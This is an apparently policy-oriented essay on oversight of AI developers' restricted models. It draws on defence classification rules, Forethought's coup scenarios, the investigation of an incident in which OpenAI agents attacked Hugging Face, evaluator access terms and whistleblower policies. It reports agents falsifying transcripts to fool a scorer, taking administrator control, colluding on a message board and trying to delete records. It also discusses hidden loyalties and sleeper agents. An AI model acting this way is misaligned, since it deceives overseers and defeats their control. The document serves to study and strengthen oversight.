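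The Pentagon's current directive, DoD (2024), provides for an oversight committee, a senior review group, a working group and a central office. Under the earlier directive, DoD (2010), the committee advised the Secretary and Deputy Secretary on governing the programmes, and the central office worked under the Deputy Secretary. The people who run a programme therefore answer to officials with authority over such programmes across the department.

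The arrangement for waived programmes is the most relevant to AI developers. Even there, a few people in a separate branch of government may know that the programme exists. They may still struggle to judge what the department tells them, because they cannot discuss it with most of their staff or with outside experts.

Overseers can also lose access through careless drafting. The Air Force's 2017 directive did not acknowledge that the Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors the government's classification system, could review the service's special access programmes. The office's director, Mark Bradley, called this an error. A programme manager who relied only on the directive might have turned the office's inspectors away in good faith.

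### The rules for cleared contractors

Private companies that hold classified information must follow Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. These rules are a closer model for an AI developer because they have to work inside a business with its own owners, executives and commercial deadlines.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires each contractor to have a senior management official who stays fully informed about the facility's classified operations. The official remains accountable for managing the facility "without delegating that accountability to a subordinate manager". The official can delegate the work, but cannot use the defense that it was the security department's job.

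She appoints two other officials in writing. The facility security officer directs the measures that protect classified information. The insider-threat official runs a programme to gather, combine and report signs that someone with access may do harm. One employee can hold both posts. All three officials must undergo a government investigation and qualify for access at the facility's level.

The senior management official chooses the people most likely to discover her own misconduct. The regulations address this weakness mainly through outside oversight. The government agency responsible for the contractor's security conducts recurring reviews, sometimes without notice, and can examine any area under the contractor's control. During reviews and investigations, the contractor must arrange private interviews with employees and hand over relevant personnel and security records on request. The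 senior management official also certifies to the agency each year that the company has inspected itself, briefed its other key managers and corrected any problems it found. Employees can report concerns to government hotlines instead of through company channels, and the contractor must tell them so.

Under the rules, the agency can also let a contractor exclude an influential executive or owner from classified information. The board must formally state that the person doesn't need access, won't have it and cannot adversely affect how the company performs its classified contracts. An AI developer's board could do the same for a founder who has no reason to use an unsafeguarded model. But most chief executives could adversely affect how the company handles such a model, so the board could not honestly make the third statement about them.

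Some contractors have another layer of oversight because a foreign owner or investor might influence them. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a company under one of four types of foreign-ownership agreement to have a government security committee, which is a permanent committee of its board. Some members are cleared directors who are also officers of the company. The others are outside directors or, depending on the agreement, trustees or proxy holders who vote the foreign owner's shares. These outsiders must be disinterested and have no previous involvement with the company or the foreign owner.

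Management selects the security officer, but the committee's chair must agree to the appointment and to any replacement. To replace an officer who kept asking awkward questions, a chief executive would have to persuade an outsider that there was a good reason. The officer attends the committee's meetings, advises it and works under its authority. The committee must also ensure that violations are investigated promptly, and each year its chair reports every breach, deliberate or accidental, to the government. The Defense Security Service, DSS (2009), told outside directors to represent the national security interests of the United States and specified which type of government official would be their main contact.

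The table sets out what each overseer may see and to whom it answers.

| Overseer | What it may see | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Special access oversight committee | Special access programmes across the Defense Department | Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Special access central office | The same programmes, which it helps to administer | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Congressional committees | Programmes within their role; for waived programmes, only a few senior people | Congress |
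| Contractor's senior management official | All classified operations at the facility | The government's security agency, through a yearly certification |
| Facility security officer | Classified work and the measures that protect it | Senior management official, or the government security committee where there is one |
| Insider-threat official | Security, computer and personnel information that may point to a threat | Senior management official, who makes the appointment |
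| Government security committee | Security policies, violations and classified work at its members' level of clearance | The government's security agency, through yearly meetings and a report |

Verstein (2018), in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, studied the agreements for foreign-linked contractors using interviews, archives and requests for government records. About 400 firms had them, including the American operations of Rolls-Royce, BAE and Siemens. He found mixed results for security. The agreements also had costs that companies might pass on to their government customers, and they encouraged a cosy relationship between officials and contractors. The government would not release a list of the companies or directors, so Verstein treated his conclusions as tentative. He thought the high cost often made such oversight a poor choice, but he was open to extending it to domestic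 military contractors.

A developer should therefore not expect good results just from adding a vetted director. The narrower parts are more useful and probably cheaper, particularly the outsider's say in replacing the security officer and the duty to report breaches to someone management does not employ.

### Whether these rules reach AI developers

A developer that holds classified information for the government has to follow Part 117 like any other contractor, but the rules protect only that information, not everything the company considers dangerous. Only a government official can classify information, so a developer's decision to keep secret a cyber model it trained on its own data does not bring the model under those rules.

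Pistillo and colleagues come closest to applying these rules to AI, with their plan for vetting models. But they do not propose a senior management official or a government security committee to oversee a developer's own restricted models.

Stix and colleagues propose oversight inside developers, drawing on the regulation of dangerous biological agents, chemicals and pesticides. An Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions about internal models and enforce the rules on their use. Access would depend on need and, possibly, a security clearance. More than one person could then question a project, but a board chosen by the chief executive would have trouble questioning him. The part of the contractor system most worth borrowing is therefore the outsider with authority over the security officer, which both proposals lack.

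### When the chief executive is the insider

A chief executive who wants to misuse a restricted model may be able to change the company's controls, while an engineer would have to get around them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, considers an extreme case in which a company leader, head of state or military official uses AI to seize control of a country.

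Leaders need other people. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or warn somebody about it. An AI developer's chief executive similarly depends on researchers and engineers. If AI systems loyal only to the chief executive could do the work of these employees, he would have much less reason to keep them satisfied, and they would lose their chance to object.

The next step is exclusive access. As models become more dangerous, a developer has good reasons to let fewer employees use them. The chief executive might exempt himself from these restrictions and from monitoring, perhaps by claiming that monitoring slows him down or creates legal risk. He could also direct more of the company's computing power to his own projects. He could end up with sole use of systems that are better than any human expert at hacking or political strategy.

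He might then use those systems to give future models a hidden loyalty, so that they appeared to serve their users or the public but secretly advanced one person's interests. If AI systems did most of the development work, he could tell them to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after that. The public would be in danger once a government or army relied on such models without knowing whom they served.

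Much of this case consists of reasoning and invented scenarios, and it depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published it. Researchers had already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. But Forethought acknowledged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that it would have been hard to hide in a prominent model without colleagues noticing. The most persuasive part is the claim that automation removes potential witnesses, because it requires no theory about the motives of AI models. Still, human employees don't always restrain their leaders. Most of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the board in November 2023.

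Much smaller abuses could begin in the same way. In a hypothetical case, a chief executive asks for an unsafeguarded cyber model without logging because he discusses confidential legal matters with it. The security department agrees. Weeks later, he uses the model to break into an employee's private email and find out whether she has been talking to a journalist. He needs only an exemption that nobody outside his control has to approve.

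### Rules of use, audits and shared access

Forethought's safeguards begin with written rules on what an AI system may do, including in the document that sets out how the developer intends its models to behave. Models should follow the law and refuse to help anyone, including a senior executive, bypass security or insert hidden loyalties. The developer should record internal use and review it across many sessions, because each request in a harmful project may look innocent on its own. These rules are less useful against someone who can obtain a model that doesn't refuse such requests, so they depend on controlling access to those models.

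Forethought therefore wants security that also constrains the most senior insiders. A developer could require several people to approve any use of a model without safeguards, allow access only through a service that logs its use, or avoid creating such a model at all. Not creating one would be the safest option against an executive, but testers need such a model. Forethought also proposes dividing development among different teams and having several people review all the code, so that no one person could change a model's loyalties. Different people should control different stages of development even after AI can do all the work.

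A digital fingerprint helps a company detect tampering with a finished model. Software calculates a short code from the model's weights, and the company stores copies of the code in several safe places. If somebody later alters the weights, a new calculation will give a different result. This check can't reveal a hidden loyalty that the model already had when the company took the fingerprint.

Audits are meant to find those earlier changes. Forethought wants outside auditors to examine the model's internals and training data and, ideally, the training code and its full history of changes. If the developer won't give outsiders this much access, internal auditors could have more access than external ones. A separate team should also try to insert a hidden loyalty and obtain an unsafeguarded model under realistic conditions, to see whether anyone notices. An audit that finds nothing would still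 be weak evidence if the developer's best models were far ahead of the auditors' tools.

Forethought recommends setting up AI systems to alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. This conflicts with other advice on AI insiders. Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing by AI models among the behaviours that could leak classified information. The two positions can probably be reconciled if the company decides in advance which requests trigger an alert and who receives it. The chief executive should not be able to remove that recipient. A model that chooses its own recipient has breached the company's controls, even if its suspicion is correct.

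The remaining safeguard is shared access, though Forethought does not recommend releasing every dangerous capability to the public. It wants employees and auditors to have models that can do AI research, so they can detect sophisticated hidden loyalties. Strong cyber models should go first to people who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring their use. Government bodies should oversee military capabilities without sharing them widely. Developers should also tell a substantial number of employees, officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies what their internal models can do.

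One objection to adding overseers is that each new person could leak a secret or help someone steal the model. Conjecture's arithmetic supports this concern. If each person is 95% reliable, expanding a group from 10 people to 13 reduces the chance of keeping a secret from 60% to 51%. At 99% reliability, it falls only from 90% to 88%. Adding overseers therefore does increase the risk, but the size of the increase depends heavily on whom the company chooses, and three carefully vetted people add far less risk than three hundred would.

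Forethought separates the risk that one actor misuses a capability from the risk that it spreads to terrorists or foreign adversaries, though both depend on who has access. Forethought strongly advises against giving access to only one actor. For the most dangerous capabilities, a few independent overseers can reduce the risk of misuse by one actor without the exposure of a public release. They also need less access than the team they oversee. A director can learn that a restricted model exists, see who has used it and question those users without being able to copy the weights. Adding overseers raises the risk of a leak somewhat, but it need not raise the risk of theft much.

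This reply is sound as long as the overseers are independent. Three directors who owe their seats to the chief executive would add little oversight while increasing the risk of leaks. Congress's access to waived programmes is a better precedent because the Pentagon does not appoint the committee members. The contractor rules are another, because they bar outside directors with previous ties to the company.

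Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power, but replies that some would be hard to remove alone, such as government oversight or contract terms enforced by technical means. It also expects many leaders to be opportunists who would never plan a coup but might take an easy opportunity. That seems more plausible for the email case than for a leader determined to take over a country, and the email case is also the one a company has a realistic chance of preventing. If the chief executive needed an independent director's signature to use the cyber model without logging, he would have to explain his request to someone he could not dismiss, and he might ask his lawyers about other options instead.

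## Who holds the records and what outside investigators may see

A chief executive can lie to an independent director, who can test his explanation only against records he could not edit. The same is true of an engineer's account of what she told an agent to do, or a security team's account of why it let a test continue. Outside researchers have begun to see some of these records at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly those that show what models did, but records of what people decided are harder to get.

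### What each record can settle

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a test could continue even though its agents were moving through the company's network. An investigator would need at least five kinds of record to establish who was responsible for that decision.

Model transcripts contain the instructions an agent received, the commands it ran and often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. They can show whether a person told the agent to exceed its limits. The researchers who run a test usually decide where to store its transcripts and could delete them. A capable agent may also be able to falsify them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some agents in the Hugging Face attack had learned to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another.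 At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts reviewed contained such entries. All the entries were small, obvious tests, apparently meant to fool an automated scorer rather than people, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

Access logs record which account used a model, when and with what permissions. Alerts show what the monitors detected and whom they notified. The alert of 27 June would help establish what the responders knew when they gave their advice. The security department normally keeps both, and its administrators, or an agent with stolen administrator credentials, could delete them.

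Staff messages are usually the best evidence of what people knew. If the team that noticed agents leaving each other messages in May told anyone in security, the warning is probably in Slack or an email. Employees can often delete their own messages, and a company that automatically deletes old messages may lose the warning even if no one meant to hide it.

Approval records show who agreed to a run, what it was for, and who allowed it to restart. A manager who approved a restart in a private chat could later delete the message or remember the conditions differently. If the approval was oral, investigators can rely only on the memories of the people they are investigating.

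Executives and the legal department can usually withhold any of these records from outsiders or redact them. Deleting records is worse than redacting them, because a later investigator or a court may be able to read a redacted passage if the company has kept the original.

### Keeping records away from the people they concern

A unit under investigation should not control its own records, even if everyone in it is honest, because whoever selects the evidence influences the findings. For their first two visits to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which the company found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search was likely to miss agents that helped with the preparations but left few traces of the attack itself. For the third visit, OpenAI provided an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for agents that used the main message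 board. The investigators expanded and revised their report significantly over the return visits. Nothing in their account suggests that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead them.

They also tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the set captured a bit over 90% of the activity. The check was possible because OpenAI had supplied two separate records of the same events. A developer could make such checks routine by having one department keep the transcripts and another keep the network logs.

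The security department can sensibly hold the records when a researcher misuses a model, but it is poorly placed to hold those from the events of June because its own responders' judgement is in question. A third office, such as internal audit, should therefore receive a copy of the records and answer for them to a committee of the board. The copy should go there automatically once an alert reaches a set severity, before anyone involved has time to alter the records. Neither the staff nor their agents should be able to overwrite the copy.

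OpenAI had no such copy of the message board, as far as the investigators' account shows. It saved the board's contents on 20 July from a service where agents had gained administrator control. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tried to edit or delete messages, but they saw no successful attempts and thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the record.

A second copy gives thieves another target, and some of these transcripts contain working attack methods. Encrypting the archive helps, and so does requiring two people from different departments to open it. The risk seems worth taking for serious incidents, though perhaps not for every transcript a company produces.

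### Legal privilege and trade secrets

Outsiders with generous access still cannot see some information. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, but excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

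Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a company seeks or receives legal advice. If Anthropic's lawyers led the internal inquiry after an incident, this exclusion might leave METR able to read the transcripts and alerts but not the notes of an interview in which an engineer explained why she had ignored an alert. METR would also have trouble challenging a claim of privilege over a document it could not read. Anthropic could reduce the problem by keeping a factual timeline, including who made each decision, separate from its lawyers' advice.

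Trade secrecy can cover much more, because almost any detail of how a developer trains its models might help a competitor. Someone familiar with evaluators' past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the same information can be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes over redactions. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts from agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. Readers probably lost little, since the investigators could paraphrase other excerpts. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model "was trained and used". That omission matters more for judging responsibility, because people at OpenAI chose how to train and use the model.

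Developers have reason to worry about leaks, since an evaluator may work for several of them. Anthropic addresses this partly by separating evaluators. The METR team at Anthropic cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic also says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

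An outsider who has read the original can also judge the redactions without revealing what they conceal. For its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted report and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, which gives readers some basis for deciding whether the missing passages matter. Readers had less basis for this in a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring that ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The researchers worked on company devices, and OpenAI accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

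### The METR and Redwood investigation

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack overlapped with that pilot but had different terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. They planned to spend two days on its premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

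METR and Redwood took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They also could not run the research model that OpenAI had restricted, which powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

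Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. The agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-looking description. When one analysis agent raised a concern about the change, a second suggested that the first might have overstated it, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

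The inquiry had seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

All seven are about the models or the test. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. The agreed dates covered the decisions to continue on 27 June and to restart on 7 July, but the investigators had no mandate to ask who made either decision. They therefore could not assign responsibility to anyone at OpenAI, and the lack of criticism in their report does not clear anyone.

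Critics complained that the team was too small, that its questions were too narrow, and that it relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. Their most serious complaint was about OpenAI's power over the report and its writers, and some refused to call the inquiry independent. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It also suggested changes beyond redactions, and the investigators revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI can decide whom to invite after the next incident, which gives any investigator who wants to return a reason to be lenient.

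The investigators disclosed most of these limitations. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text noted it. They praised OpenAI for sharing more data when they pointed out gaps. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

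Given this admission, the report's tone and its choices about which findings to emphasise are less reliable than its findings about what the agents did. Those findings are fairly reliable because they draw on more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted, and the investigators tested the set for gaps.

The terms were still better than those evaluators had before. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that evaluators needed its approval to publish results from pre-release testing. It also had the final say over what went into its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. As late as June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post in which METR (2026) reported its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, OpenAI could still remove facts, but the investigators had secured the right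 to tell readers the conditions they had worked under.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

METR had asked for much more in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, a proposal it published on 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI. The proposal calls for companies to log misalignment incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

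Investigators would first establish what the models did, which safeguards were active and whether the models would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would remove the cause or only the symptom.

The second part requires deeper access. Investigators would have to run the models to see whether the behaviour recurred in similar situations. They would also interview staff and use automated classifiers to search the training data for earlier examples. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests ablation, in which researchers leave out part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. This could take weeks or months, so METR would allow a narrower inquiry first, to give the public the basic facts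 quickly.

Six of the seven questions investigated at OpenAI resemble ones in METR's proposal, and OpenAI requested the seventh, about the design of the test. The agreement left out whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm, and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could hardly have answered the last two questions without running the research model or studying its training.

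Even the full proposal is mainly a way to explain models. None of the questions The Decoder describes is about which employee approved a run or ignored a warning, but the answers would show investigators where to look. If the training data contained hundreds of rewarded escapes, they would next examine the approval for that training run, and then the messages between the people who saw the results. A board committee could commission this second inquiry while the technical one was still under way.

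### The embedded evaluators' terms

An investigator who arrives after an incident depends on whatever records have survived, while an embedded evaluator might see a decision as it is being made. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo wanted evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described a much narrower role, defining outside assessments as ones that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about capabilities and safeguards. Someone who tests claims usually stays with the subjects the company has chosen, and so may miss problems that an evaluator with an employee's access could come across.

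Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. The arrangement is also in tension with Anthropic's own criteria, which according to Clubic require evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially.

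METR joined in October on much better terms. Anthropic cannot veto its findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it disagrees with a redaction. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is the only evaluator in the top of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but receive less information. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow reviews and need permission to publish. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing one chapter of the August risk report.

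OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted researchers who thought the result fell well short. The table compares both companies' terms. OpenAI's terms are taken mainly from the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

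| Developer and evaluator | Staff and messages | Models and architecture | Funding | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Staff may share information as with colleagues; internal tools roughly equal to those of company risk assessors | Broad access; architecture excluded unless Anthropic approves sharing it | METR's standard policy is to take no payment for independent assessments | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
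| Anthropic and Accenture | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's | Anthropic pays | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Staff whom OpenAI approves; no Slack | Selected models, checkpoints, code and training data | Not clear | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Not clear for staff; no Slack | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | METR's standard policy, as above | Not clear |
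| OpenAI and Transluce | Researchers who can give context; no Slack | Selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | Not clear | No public results about models that exist only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not clear for staff; no Slack | Internals of models during training | Not clear | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

OpenAI's position on access to architecture details is hard to compare with Anthropic's. ITPro reported that OpenAI's general list of what assessors may see includes source code and technical documentation. An assessor could presumably learn a good deal about a model's design from these, but each assessor receives only what OpenAI agrees the evaluation needs.

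Outside investigators at Anthropic and OpenAI differ more in what they examine than in what they can access. METR can publish on Anthropic's practices, so it could in principle report that managers had approved a risky test without reading the request. OpenAI's four assessors examine models, monitors and tests, but as thezvi points out, none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. At OpenAI, METR may set its own priorities only within the one training run, a scope OpenAI acknowledged was narrower than METR's proposed survey of misbehaviour. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI also regarded the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

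Slack is the most obvious gap. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who added that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Without staff messages, an assessor may learn that a monitor raised an alarm but not that engineers dismissed it. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

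Goodfire's arrangement provides useful engineering help more than outside scrutiny. Its work is mainly for the staff whose models it examines, and thezvi compared it to contract work. Transluce plans a second, longer assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect release decisions. That assessment would come closer to examining human responsibility than the first, which lasts six weeks.

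Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but says the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, while a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. METR, which reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, is at least less vulnerable to losing a client than a firm that depends on such contracts.

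### When OpenAI will not confirm what an employee said

Apollo accepted narrower terms than those it had called for in September. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will test four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold data that is commercially sensitive or that it cannot feasibly or securely share, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

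Apollo cannot publish anything based on its discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that and explain how this limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that monitoring of an internal coding model was off for three weeks. If she is not on the approved list and approached Apollo herself, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. If she is on the list, Apollo can look for proof elsewhere, such as in the monitoring records. If it finds a three-week gap there, it can publish the finding on its own authority, although OpenAI could still ask it to leave out some of the evidence.

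If Apollo doesn't have those records, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirms the gap, Apollo can report it. Otherwise the public learns only that Apollo asked OpenAI to confirm something an employee had said, and that OpenAI did not.

A refusal would not show that the engineer was right. OpenAI might refuse because she was mistaken, because nobody could check in time, or because the answer would be embarrassing or reveal a secret. The promise not to hide unfavourable findings applies to redactions and withheld data, but it isn't clear whether it also covers attestations.

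How much a refusal should change a reader's mind depends on how often OpenAI refuses when a claim is true and how often when it is false. If it refused, for example, in 80% of cases where the claim was true and 60% where it was false, a reader who had thought the engineer's claim equally likely to be true or false should then put the chance that it is true at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. If OpenAI refused in only 20% of the false cases, because it usually showed that the claims were false, the figure would be 80%. If its policy were to refuse every time, the figure would stay at 50%.

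Apollo could therefore make refusals more informative by reporting how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI granted and which of the four claims each concerned. If even one refusal leaves Apollo unable to say whether monitoring covered an internal model, readers should treat the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use as unverified for that model, however many other tests went well.

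The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong and a rumour under Apollo's name could do real damage. But OpenAI also learns from the request for confirmation that somebody has talked. If only four people on the approved list knew about the monitoring gap, the company could soon work out which of them it might have been.

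## Employees who raise concerns

An employee who finds a fault in a developer's controls can report it without waiting for an outside evaluator to ask. For example, an engineer who knows that nobody monitored an internal coding model for three weeks could tell her manager, use a reporting line, try to reach the board, call a regulator or talk to a journalist. Her protection depends on which of these she chooses.

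OpenAI's rules are in its *Raising Concerns Policy*, revised in January (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has published less. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises employees of AI companies, Anthropic's main public document covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that were not public when AIWI reviewed the document.

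| Who hears the concern | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Retaliation banned; details shared only with people who need them, though the manager knows who spoke | Retaliation banned; detailed terms for managers not clear |
| Internal channel | Anonymous Integrity Line, run by the Compliance team | Anonymous reporting tool for suspected breaches of the scaling policy |
| Board | Compliance decides whether to pass a safety concern up; an anonymous reporter stays anonymous | The 2024 scaling policy promised a route to directors for reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer |
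| Regulator | Staff may report without telling the company; trade secrets only in legally protected disclosures | Company says it protects external reports; detailed terms not clear |
| Public | No general protection, with limited exceptions in the European Union; trade secrets barred | The 2024 scaling policy promised that non-disparagement terms would not stop staff raising safety concerns |

### Inside the company

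OpenAI protects anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. The protection covers people who turn out to be mistaken, but not those who know their claim is false. The ban on retaliation applies to the treatment of both employees and contractors, and it prohibits dismissal as well as subtler retaliation, such as deliberately isolating someone.

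OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary project discussions, because judging them takes context. Employees who don't get a concern resolved that way, or don't feel safe starting there, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line. OpenAI says it cannot use the line's metadata to identify anonymous reporters, but it can send them questions through the line. This anonymity protects reporters well in a large department, but less so in a small team doing sensitive work.

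OpenAI handles a report differently depending on whether it classifies it as misconduct or an AI safety concern. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, check for conflicts of interest and assign an investigator who collects documents and interviews people. It normally gives an update within 30 days. For an AI safety concern, Compliance consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may then refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that the process for safety concerns is not a formal investigation.

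The monitoring gap is misconduct if somebody switched off the monitor in deliberate breach of a safety policy, but probably a safety concern if somebody forgot to switch it back on. The engineer may not know which happened, and Compliance has to choose a process before anyone has established the facts. It would be safer to treat an unexplained gap as possible misconduct until somebody has checked the logs.

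AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the revised policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI developer had published. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none at the time. AIWI found that the revision at least partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations. However, the policy gives employees who disagree with the outcome no appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. It also doesn't show how independent Compliance is from the executives whose decisions it reviews. AIWI warned that the promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court beyond what the law already requires, since most American technology companies can dismiss staff at will.

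At Anthropic, anonymous reports about the scaling policy go through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff of organisations that test Anthropic's models also seem able to use the channel. The officer is well placed to understand a report, but some reports will question the officer's own decisions, so the promised route to directors is important. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic publicly listed three main channels for safety concerns and gave further details in a survey, including technical protections for confidentiality. Survey answers are a poor substitute for the full terms, which an employee needs when deciding whether to risk her job.

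### Regulators, reporters and the old agreements

OpenAI tells staff that they are "always free" to report concerns to government bodies, including regulators, law enforcement agencies and Congress. Its policy specifically mentions the California attorney general's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues. When it announced the revision, OpenAI said that it still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. The engineer could therefore lawfully send a technical document to the attorney general but lose her job for sending the same document to a newspaper.

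The European appendix describes broader protection, which might give an engineer in Dublin a defence that a colleague in San Francisco lacks. According to the appendix, EU law may protect employees who go public if an earlier report brought no proper action within the legal time limit. It may also protect them if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

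Reporting only inside the company can also leave an American employee exposed to retaliation. AIWI notes that, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Digital Realty*, the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Act concerns securities law, so this matters most when an employee believes the company has misled investors about a danger.

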